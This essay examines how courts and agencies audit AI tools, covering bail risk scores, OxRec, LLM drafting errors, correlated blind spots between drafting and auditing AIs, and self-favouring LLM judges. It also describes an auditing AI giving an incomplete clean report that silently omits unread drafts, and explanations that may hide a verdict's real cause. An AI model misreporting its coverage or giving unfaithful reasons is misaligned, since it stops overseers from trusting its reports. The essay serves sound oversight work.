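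| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to follow it, whether it was strict or lenient. This had a larger effect on which people had to pay than on how many did.

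It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because the cases with and without the recommendation should contain about the same share of people who would have turned up to court after such a release. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 620 of these people per 1,000 cases without the recommendation, and to 640 with it. The recommendation has then spared 20 people per 1,000 cases an unnecessary cash bail, even though nobody knows how many others still got one. In the real trial, the differences in the judge's error rates were too small to distinguish from zero for all three outcomes.

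The recommendation alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing more unnecessary cash bail. The judge therefore corrected some of the tool's harshness, but decided about equally well without seeing the recommendation. For missed court dates, though, the data clearly favored the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that, the result was ambiguous, and no weighting the researchers tried clearly favored the tool.

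They also tested Llama 3, an early open-weight language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. However, it saw only twelve facts about each person, whereas the judge held a hearing. The result is also mostly of historical interest now, since current models are far more capable.

According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), a single judge held all the hearings, and another judge might treat the tool quite differently. The journal version by Ben-Michael and colleagues (September 2025) still relies on interim data. More important for an auditor, nobody planted a fault in the tool, so the trial cannot show whether the judge would have noticed one.

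### Ignoring a score and correcting it

Studies of courts suggest that judges often depart from risk scores. In an older study of Kentucky, Megan Stevenson found that releases rose after judges had to start considering a risk score, but the rise faded. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that her later work with Jennifer Doleac on a sentencing tool in Virginia also found that the tool's influence declined over time. They conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on judges, and they see no sign of over-reliance.

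Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges and found that they used scores selectively. This could explain why a tool with a small average effect can still matter a great deal to some defendants. If a judge ignores the score in 900 clear cases and follows it in 100 doubtful ones, the average effect will look small, but a wrong score could keep any of those 100 people in jail.

When judges do reject a score, they may make the decision worse. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts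 misconduct. An agency that reports a 30% override rate as proof of human oversight has therefore shown little. An auditor would need to know which cases the judges overrode and how those cases turned out.

### Why 78% agreement does not prove over-reliance

Dutch probation officers seem more likely than American judges to defer to their tool. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgment matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases and the results of the tools for sexual offences in 82.1%, according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid.

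The service set up the work in a way that encouraged officers to agree with the software. After an officer had gathered information about a person's housing, job and attitudes, the software showed the OxRec score, copied it into the report and immediately prompted the officer for their own judgment. An officer who disagreed had to give reasons. A training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that if the tool rated someone low risk and the officer thought medium, the officer could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the medium category and adjust their judgment accordingly. But the faulty software was typically off by about five points for general reoffending, so a margin of a point or two meant little.

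The five officers the inspectorate interviewed said the score counted as much as their own assessment, could settle a doubtful case, and left them with less to think through and justify. But some added that they still had to explain their assessment in full and could certainly depart from the tool.

The Dutch officers' 78% agreement with the score does not prove that they mostly copied it. In Dane County, the judge matched 69.9% of recommendations without seeing them, because the judge and the tool used much of the same information. A judge who set cash bail in the same number of cases but chose them at random would have matched the tool about 57% of the time. Showing the judge the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If the Dutch officers had not seen the score, they might still have matched it 72% of the time, or only 50%. The inspectorate accepts that nobody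 can tell, since the officers never recorded a judgment before seeing the score.

Some agreement with a tool is also desirable. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies as evidence that risk tools are generally more accurate than unstructured human judgment. Seena Fazel also worked on the Dutch validation of OxRec. An officer who follows a tool that works may be acting sensibly in a doubtful case, but the Dutch officers were unknowingly following faulty scores.

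Officers still disagreed with OxRec about 9,600 times a year, and those disagreements could have served as a warning. Because of the swapped formulas, scores were too low for many detained people and too high for many people who were not detained. Suppose that, among 1,000 detained people, officers placed 180 in a higher category than the tool did and 40 in a lower one. Suppose also that, among 1,000 people who were not detained, they placed 60 higher and 160 lower. No single disagreement would look odd, but the pattern would give an auditor a good reason to check how the software treats detention. If officers mostly deferred to the score, the pattern would be too weak to notice.

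### Errors in AI drafts

Judges can miss errors in a language model's draft, even though somebody can look up its quotations and citations. Such errors should be easier to catch than those in a risk score, which gives an official very little to check by eye. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that the two American federal judges whom the Senate investigated had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out allegations that did not exist, misstated case outcomes and invented quotations. The Prompt's *AI in the Courtroom* names the judges as Henry T. Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey. Both acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft the orders, PYMNTS reports.

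In both cases the court missed the errors and published them in an order, and the litigants caught them. We can't tell from two cases how often this happens. Other judges may have quietly corrected hundreds of bad drafts, or signed some that nobody has challenged.

Litigants cannot catch errors when they are absent. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. When they don't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by "default judgment" after staff check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case for this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have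 reduced the amount. Human review without AI is therefore a fairly low standard for an AI system to beat.

The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on, then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. Students who used it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. One requirement was proof that the debt had passed properly from one owner to the next. Both groups missed half of the defects in that proof, though there were only six.

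This is encouraging, but the students had ten minutes per case, a checklist, and training that same day. If a court adopted the assistant mainly to save time, its staff might check the quotations less carefully.

Evidence from medicine gives another reason for caution. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. It also measured two things that an overall accuracy figure hides:

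| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, and accepted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Citations seem to have made the physicians more trusting whether or not the advice was right. Because the model was usually right, the second row rests on far fewer cases than the first, and its exact figures are uncertain. The result also may not apply to the Los Angeles assistant, which links to a page of the case file that a reviewer can read in seconds. But a court should not assume that adding citations makes its staff check more.

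The largest experiment with real judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges who had both JudgeGPT and the training in its use, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly.

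The fall in appeals is only weak evidence that judges caught the assistant's errors. If JudgeGPT misstates a precedent and neither side notices, nobody appeals on that ground. Specific training appeared to shift judges toward using it to improve their own text and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, which may be the more useful finding for a court. A judge can see at once whether an edited paragraph still means what she intended, but has to do some research to check an answer about the law.

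Checking also takes time that agencies may already have counted as savings. Probation staff in England and Wales used Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026, and it reportedly cut note-taking time by 50%. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, warn that careful checking of AI outputs can add to the workload. At five minutes per summary, checking would have taken about 67,000 hours. An auditor should find out whether the 50% figure accounts for checking time.

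They also describe a police trial in Hertfordshire in which officers used language models to write witness statements. The officers saved time, but their colleagues and prosecutors then had to disclose every version of each statement. Disclosure is a nuisance for the police, but the versions would be valuable to an auditor because they show what the officers corrected and what they let through.

### Testing the person and the tool together

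An auditor who examines only the software learns how often it is wrong, but not how many of its errors end up in decisions. To find out, the auditor could plant known errors in mock files and see which judges and officials catch them.

Suppose that 50 officers at a probation service agree to take part. The auditor writes six mock files, and a panel of experienced officers settles the right risk category for each. Every participant sees two of the files with no score, two with a correct score and two with a wrong one. The auditor rotates the files so that each appears in all three forms about equally often. This gives 100 judgments of each kind, and the results might look like this:

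| What the officer saw | Right category |
|---|---|
| No score | 70 of 100 |
| Correct score | 82 of 100 |
| Wrong score | 45 of 100 |

In this invented example, officers are right 70% of the time on their own, 82% when the tool gives the right category and 45% when it gives the wrong one. A wrong score does more harm than a correct one does good, so whether the service should use the tool depends on how often it is right. If the tool is right in 80% of cases, officers using it will be right about 75% of the time (0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 45%), which is better than they manage alone. If a coding fault cuts the tool's accuracy to 60%, they will be right only 67% of the time, and the service would do better to switch it off. The break-even point is a tool accuracy of about 68%. The service needs the audit of the software to measure the tool's accuracy and the test of the officers to calculate the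 break-even point.

To test whether officers catch wrong scores, the auditor should mix mock files into their ordinary work over a few months, because officers who see several wrong scores in one afternoon will become suspicious. The officers would know that the test was running but not which files belonged to it, and the service would have to stop any mock report from reaching a court.

The planted errors should also vary in difficulty. Most officers would probably question a score of 8% for a man with ten recent convictions. Hardly anyone could spot that a score of 27% should have been 32%, even though the error puts the person in the wrong category. If officers miss nearly all small errors like this, training them to be more alert will not help much, and the service should focus on testing the software.

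The same test could measure anchoring. Half of the officers would record their own judgment before seeing the score, and the other half would see the score first, as the Dutch officers did. If wrong scores misled far fewer officers in the first group, the service could change the order of the screens. It would then also have a record of every case in which an officer changed their judgment after seeing the score, which the 78% figure doesn't show. Some officers might start rushing their first answer to see the score, so the auditor should check periodically whether those answers are becoming less accurate.

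For a drafting tool, the auditor could plant errors like those in the two federal orders, such as an invented quotation or an allegation that nobody made. Court attorneys would review the drafts in the time they normally have, which in Los Angeles might be four minutes rather than ten. Some drafts should contain no planted errors; otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every draft would get a perfect score. If the reviewers are judges, the judiciary's own supervisor would probably have to run the test.

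## Is an auditing AI easier to question than the system it audits?

If court staff miss many of the errors that an auditor plants in AI drafts, the court could add an auditing AI as another check. That would be worth paying for only if the auditing AI caught the drafting tool's faults. People would also need a way to challenge its verdicts, because if the court can't find out why it approved a tool, the court has only another unexplained answer. An auditing AI might catch most of the drafting tool's mistakes but give useless reasons, or it might give good reasons for every fault it finds but miss most faults.

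### When two systems miss the same fault

Correlated failure is the tendency of two checkers to miss the same faults. Suppose that 1,000 eviction files each contain a trap, such as a precedent that a later court overruled, and that the drafting tool falls for it in 200 of them. The auditing AI would also overlook the trap in 200 of the 1,000 files. If the two sets of files overlap only by chance, the auditing AI misses 20% of the 200 bad drafts, and 40 get past both systems. If the systems have similar blind spots, more get past. The general formula is:

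Pr(both miss) = pA pB + r × √[pA(1−pA) pB(1−pB)]

pA and pB are the shares of faults that systems A and B miss, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both systems miss the same files. If each system misses 20% of faults, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation (r) | Bad drafts that get past both | Bad drafts the auditing AI catches |
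|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (4% of files) | 160 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 120 (12%) | 80 of 200 |
| 1 | 200 (20%) | 0 of 200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the auditing AI would catch only 40% of the faults this drafting tool makes, even though its vendor could truthfully advertise that the AI catches 80% of faults. An ordinary accuracy test would produce the 80% figure rather than the 40% figure the court needs.

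Adding more auditing AIs helps less than one might expect. If every pair in a panel of n has correlation r, the panel provides about as much information as this many independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where five members of one family tell a pollster less than five strangers do. At a correlation of r = 0.5, three auditing AIs count as 1.5 independent opinions, nine count as 1.8 and a hundred count as 1.98. No panel at that correlation reaches two, because the formula approaches 1/r as the number of auditors, n, grows.

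Human experts have this problem too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are hard and different people get them wrong.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

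Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 29 of those, or 9%. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. A majority vote did no better than the best single model, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

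People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. That estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that human reviewers share fewer errors than these models.

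Most of those models are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in cases where the researchers already knew the right choice. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

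The same study included five smaller open-weight models, which were right only about 66% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the stronger models. A court might therefore do better to pair a strong model with a weak one. Putting the study's averages into the formula gives these results for 1,000 comparisons:

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
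| Two strong models | 48 | 65 |
| One strong, one weak | 36 | 348 |
| Two weak models | 160 | 359 |

The mixed pair lets 12 fewer errors through than the two strong models, but a person has to settle 283 more disagreements. Whether the mixed pair is better depends on how much harm an error does and how long each disagreement takes to settle. Strong models' errors are highly correlated, and they share a larger proportion of them than weak models do, but the table shows that far fewer errors get past both because strong models make so few.

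It isn't clear why strong models fail together. Hossain and colleagues retrained three small models with a common method for improving AI judgments, and their errors did not become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports shared errors across hundreds of models. In one set of 71, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

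The evidence closest to court work comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions, each with three wrong options. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting often failed to select the correct answer.

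The test itself caused some of this overlap. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not seen, and one had a misprinted option. The models also had no internet access, whereas a real auditing AI should be able to look up the law. It will need to, because only about half of the legal rules the models cited in their written answers were correct. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from authoritative sources, not from polling more models. If a court can afford only one of a second auditing AI and a good legal database, the database looks like the better purchase.

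### AI judges that prefer familiar answers

A drafting tool and an auditing AI may run on the same underlying model, in which case the auditing AI is effectively grading its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-grading in eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American clinicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places.

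Hiding which model wrote each answer did not stop models from ranking their own answers higher. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, the effect shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models seem to respond to something in the text, perhaps its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Using another model from the same company may not help either, because models ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than other companies' models did. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher.

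Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a less striking explanation for many earlier findings of this kind. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it poorly. They therefore took questions that a model had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. A model that favours itself should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the replacement. In about half of the earlier results, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

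An auditing AI may approve a bad draft because it prefers its own text or because the legal question is too hard for it. The reason makes little difference to a tenant, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem. If the AI prefers its own text, the court should switch to another company's model. If the question is too hard, switching may not help, and the court needs to use a better model or give the AI access to the law.

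Switching to a different company's model may also be difficult. Learned Hand, the drafting assistant in the Los Angeles pilot, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an auditor who switches has to do without three of the strongest suppliers. Audit offices that keep confidential files on their own computers face a similar limit, because they need models they can download. A weaker auditing model may also underrate the system it audits. Kim and colleagues found that when a model marked others against its own answers, it gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever it had made a mistake. It also gave too much credit to less accurate models.

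AI judges have other biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists research on preferences for longer answers, a particular tone, majority views, and answers in certain positions in a list. Length had a large effect in the medical study, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better. An auditing AI with this bias might favor long-winded court orders.

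The order in which an AI judge sees two answers can change its verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open-weight families compare pairs of answers, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. The models also gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, although no model judged its own text. Much of this preference was associated with how predictable the judge found the wording. Newer models may be more consistent, but an auditor can easily check for reversals by running each comparison in both orders, and can send any that occur to a person.

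An auditor can avoid many of these biases by not asking the AI for grades. In the test with paired eviction files, the AI only counts changed recommendations. It doesn't judge which draft is better, so a bias toward long or familiar text is unlikely to affect the result.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade who appoints and pays the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

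| Grade | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
| 3 | No shared AI component, and checks that anyone can repeat | Records that the provider could not have fabricated in the first place |

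The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even if a regulator has complete legal independence, its audit gets 0 if it runs the court's model on the system's own account of its work. If a vendor won't disclose which model its product uses, the audit can't get more than 1 for shared components. This rule is sensible for courts because it gives vendors a reason to disclose the model.

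Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge a gap in the scale for evidence, which is that a record can be impossible to alter and still be incomplete. If a tool read only the first 200 pages of a 300-page case file, an auditor could learn nothing about the last 100 from even a perfectly secure record of that reading. They therefore propose that each important record state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the tool finished reading.

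The paper calculates that a conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from assumed values, not from a test of real auditors. The calculation assumes an internal team that uses a second AI agent from the same model family as the first. Each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses come from components the two agents share, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. The team then reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which gives 5.9%. With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the paper warns against treating it as a forecast for any real system.

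A comparison within the same model is more useful. An outside firm that uses the court's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at catching. For an internal team with different technology and secure records, the figure is 51.6%. That higher figure also depends on assumptions, but it is still about 31% when Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the different technology helps less. If they are even roughly right, a court that pays for an outside auditor should ask which model the auditor uses before asking who owns the firm.

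The grades would be more convincing if somebody tested them. Researchers could plant the same faults in a drafting tool's work, have auditing AIs with grades from 0 to 3 look for them, and see whether higher grades go with fewer shared misses. They should also count false alarms, because an auditing AI that flags every draft would catch every fault.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

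A language model can always produce a reason for its verdict. Researchers call the reason "faithful" if it accurately reflects the process that led to the verdict. An unfaithful reason can still be persuasive, and may hide the real cause of a mistake.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether models explain their own decisions faithfully, because a model has no access to the internal processes that generate its output. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, so an auditor who plans to use an auditing AI's explanations should test it with them switched on. Models that perform equally well can explain their decisions quite differently, so two equally accurate auditing AIs might give a court conflicting reasons for the same finding.

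Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests. One is to ask the model what change to the text would reverse its verdict. Suppose an auditing AI flags a draft order, citing a sentence that misdescribes a precedent. The auditor corrects the sentence and runs the AI again. If it still flags the draft, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete. If the flag disappears, the reason passes this test, but the auditor should also try an unrelated edit of similar length, in case any change would have removed the flag.

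Larger models do better on this kind of test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its suggested edits changed its verdict. This is good evidence that explanations are improving, and it weakens the claim that a model's explanations are always worthless. But passing the test shows only that the edit was enough to change the verdict. Other factors that the explanation left out may also have affected the verdict.

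*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of it, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A vendor that says its auditing AI gives faithful explanations should therefore have to name the test it used and show results on legal documents.

An auditing AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose it can't open 600 of the court's 12,000 drafts and reports that it found no invented citations. The statement is true of the drafts it read, but the court will assume it covers all of them. The state auditor can prevent this without understanding the model, because ordinary software can check whether each of the 12,000 drafts has a result and list the 600 that don't.

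### A risk formula and the language model that audits it

If a county court's risk assessment tool is a formula with twelve variables, a defence lawyer can see, for example, that her client got two points for being under 25 and one for a missed court date. Because she knows how much each factor added, she can recalculate the score on paper and argue that the judge should give her client's age less weight, though the judge may disagree.

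Now suppose an auditing AI examines the formula and concludes that it is "suitable for use in this county". The AI is in one sense easier to question than the formula, because the lawyer can type a question and get an answer in plain English. But she can't trace the conclusion through the billions of numbers inside the model, and if she asks again she may get a different reason. The auditing AI is therefore much more opaque than the formula. If the court had used a language model to score defendants, the two would be about equally opaque.

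Defendants could be worse off if a criminal court adopted a presumption like Caputo's in favour of audited systems and accepted the auditing AI's approval as the audit. The lawyer could no longer win just by showing that the formula treats age oddly. She would also have to explain why the AI was wrong to accept the formula, without being able to see how the AI decided.

For a tool this simple, it is better to have the AI write a short program that checks the score for every combination of inputs, as the Dutch inspectorate did with OxRec. People can read the program, run it on their own computers and find mistakes in it, so it doesn't matter much that a language model wrote it. Ghanem and Al-Bander give fixed checks of this kind their top grade for shared components if the data also reaches the checks independently. They point out that such a program checks only what its author thought to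 check. If the specification gives too much weight to age, a program that compares the software with the specification will report no errors.

### When an opaque auditor is good enough

Supporters of auditing AI can reply that nobody needs to know how an auditor found a fault if anyone can confirm it. For the systems under audit, Verma and colleagues similarly define auditability as the capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, whether or not the system can explain itself, though they add that explanations help. The same reasoning can apply to the auditor. If an auditing AI had flagged the wrong drug weight in OxRec, a clerk could have confirmed the error by comparing the code with the published formula, without knowing why the AI had looked there.

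How far this reply works depends on what the auditing AI reports:

| Report | Can people check it without knowing how the AI reached it? |
|---|---|
| A number in the code differs from the published one | Yes, by comparing the two |
| A cited case doesn't exist | Yes, by searching for it |
| Recommendations change with the tenant's surname | Yes, by running the paired files again |
| A draft misdescribes a precedent | Usually, though lawyers may disagree |
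| A draft is of poor quality | Only by making a fresh judgment |
| There are no serious faults | Not from the report alone |

The reply is convincing for the first few rows, which cover a lot of useful audit work. It is weakest for a clean report, because there is no finding to look up. Correlated failure also does the most damage in this case, since an auditing AI that shares the drafting tool's blind spots will tend to give the tool a clean report.

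An auditor can get some idea of how far to trust a clean report by planting faults and counting how many the auditing AI catches. But randomly chosen planted faults would measure the 80% from the eviction example, not the 40%. To estimate the 40%, the auditor needs mistakes that the drafting tool made itself and that someone else found, such as litigants, appeal judges or a human reviewer who read a random sample of drafts. Suppose the auditing AI catches 80 of 100 planted faults but only 40 of 100 real ones of similar difficulty. If the drafting tool goes wrong at 20% of the points where such a mistake is possible, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the two systems' errors, and the court should trust the AI's clean reports much less than its 80% score suggests.

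## Who audits the auditor, and where the checking can stop

A court can test an auditing AI by planting faults for it to find, but whoever chooses the faults might choose easy ones. A second examiner could check that choice, but would then need checking too. If a verdict counts only once someone trustworthy has checked whoever gave it, then a chain of auditors fails however long it is, because nobody has checked the last one.

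In practice, extra checkers help, but each one costs more per fault caught than the one before. Suppose 1,000 draft orders contain faults, and each checker costs $50,000 and catches 80% of the faults that reach it.

| Checker | Faults caught | Faults left | Cost per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 200 | $62.50 |
| Second | 160 | 40 | $312.50 |
| Third | 32 | 8 | $1,562.50 |

If a fault does about $1,000 of harm, the court should stop after two checkers. This assumes that the checkers honestly report what they find and don't share blind spots. Correlated failure makes the second assumption doubtful.

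Leonid Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", discusses how to keep enforcers honest. Hurwicz treats a set of rules as a game. Lawmakers design a game that contains only permitted moves, but people play a larger one in which a guard can also take a bribe. The rules work only if obeying them is the best choice for everyone in the larger game, including the guards. Hiring a second guard to watch the first adds another player who can take bribes. Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could still end with people whose own values or interests would lead them to step in without being watched. With a bail tool, that might be a defendant whose freedom depends on the score.

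The economist David Rahman proposed in "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012) that an employer should occasionally ask workers in secret to break the rules, and pay the monitor for reporting it. Planting faults in a court's AI system gives its auditor the same reason to look. Somebody still has to plant the faults honestly, but that is a small job, and the court can publish the list after the test.

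Michael Power, an accounting scholar, was more pessimistic. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself, and that an audit can move trust from one group to another without adding any. If a court buys a certificate for its bail tool, the public has to take the certifier's word for the tool's quality instead of the court's, and may know no more about the tool than before.

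There are three ways to avoid an endless chain of auditors checking auditors. Audit offices can review one another, so none goes unchecked. Auditors can publish findings that anyone can reproduce, so readers don't need to trust the auditor. Or the final decision can go to someone the public can remove.

### Audit offices that review one another

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, publishes guidance on how one country's office can review another's. In 2014, for example, the German, French and Swedish offices reviewed how the European Court of Auditors examines whether EU spending achieves its aims. Foreign reviewers don't depend on the host's government for their jobs or budgets, and they know the work well enough to notice when an audit file contains too little evidence.

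These reviews are voluntary, however. The office under review invites the reviewers and agrees on the scope with them, so an office that is worried about its audits of AI could leave those audits out. American state audit offices have less choice if they follow GAO's auditing standards, which require an outside review at least every three years. Auditors from other states often do this review.

Two offices that review each other also have a reason to be lenient. If Sweden reviewed France, France reviewed Germany and Germany reviewed Sweden, no two offices could trade favours directly, but auditors might still go easy on colleagues they will meet again at conferences.

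Power's criticism applies to peer review too, because reviewers mostly check whether an office has sound procedures and followed them in a sample of audits. An audit can follow those procedures and still reach the wrong conclusion. Reviewers would learn more by repeating part of an audit without seeing the original results.

Suppose the home office found 40 faults in a benefits model, and a foreign team then found 30, of which 20 were already on the home office's list. The foreign team caught half of the home office's faults. If it also caught half of all the faults, there are about 60 in total. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. If both teams tend to overlook the same faults, more than ten remain, but even a rough minimum gives the public an estimate of what the audits missed, which a review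 of procedures cannot provide.

### Two looks at New York employers

New York has an example of one public body rechecking another's work. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. The law does not concern courts, but it created several layers of checking. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that it binds city agencies as well as private employers. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the state comptroller audits the department.

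In December 2025 the comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, whereas the department had found one. If all were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

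A gap of 17 to one is hard to explain by differences of opinion, though these breaches were possible, not proven. The state auditors may have missed some too. According to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Anyone can see that a company's website has no bias audit, but the website doesn't show whether the company broke the law or just doesn't use such software.

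The bias audits are also narrow, and few could be found. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all those they could find by early November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They note that even some of the people who carried out such audits don't regard them as full evaluations. According to *Null Compliance*, the audits measure only disparate impact, meaning whether the software favours some groups over others, and only by race and gender. Software that rejected good applicants of every race and gender at random could pass. The comptroller examined whether the city enforced the law effectively, so even a perfect result would have shown only that employers were having these narrow audits done.

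The city department committed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* warned clients to expect more aggressive enforcement. It pointed to increased funding and staffing, but also credited Sam Levine, who had become commissioner about ten months earlier and brought his approach from the FTC. He might have stepped up enforcement even without an audit. Examining the same 32 companies again would show whether the department now finds more of the breaches.

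An earlier audit by the comptroller has had less effect. In August 2026 he reported that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). His office could expose the delay, but after three years the city had still not finished the work.

### Repeating the OxRec calculation

Readers need to trust an auditor much less if they can repeat the work behind a finding. The Dutch audit of OxRec is a good test of this because the tool's formula is public and an annex to the audit describes the simulation. Following that annex closely reveals a weakness in the audit's best-known number.

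The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid reported that OxRec gave the wrong risk category for general reoffending in 21% of all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, counting each combination equally. The probation service uses OxRec about 43,500 times a year, so even if no two people had the same answers, a year's cases would cover only 1.5% of the combinations. The 21% is therefore mostly an average over combinations that match no one assessed that year.

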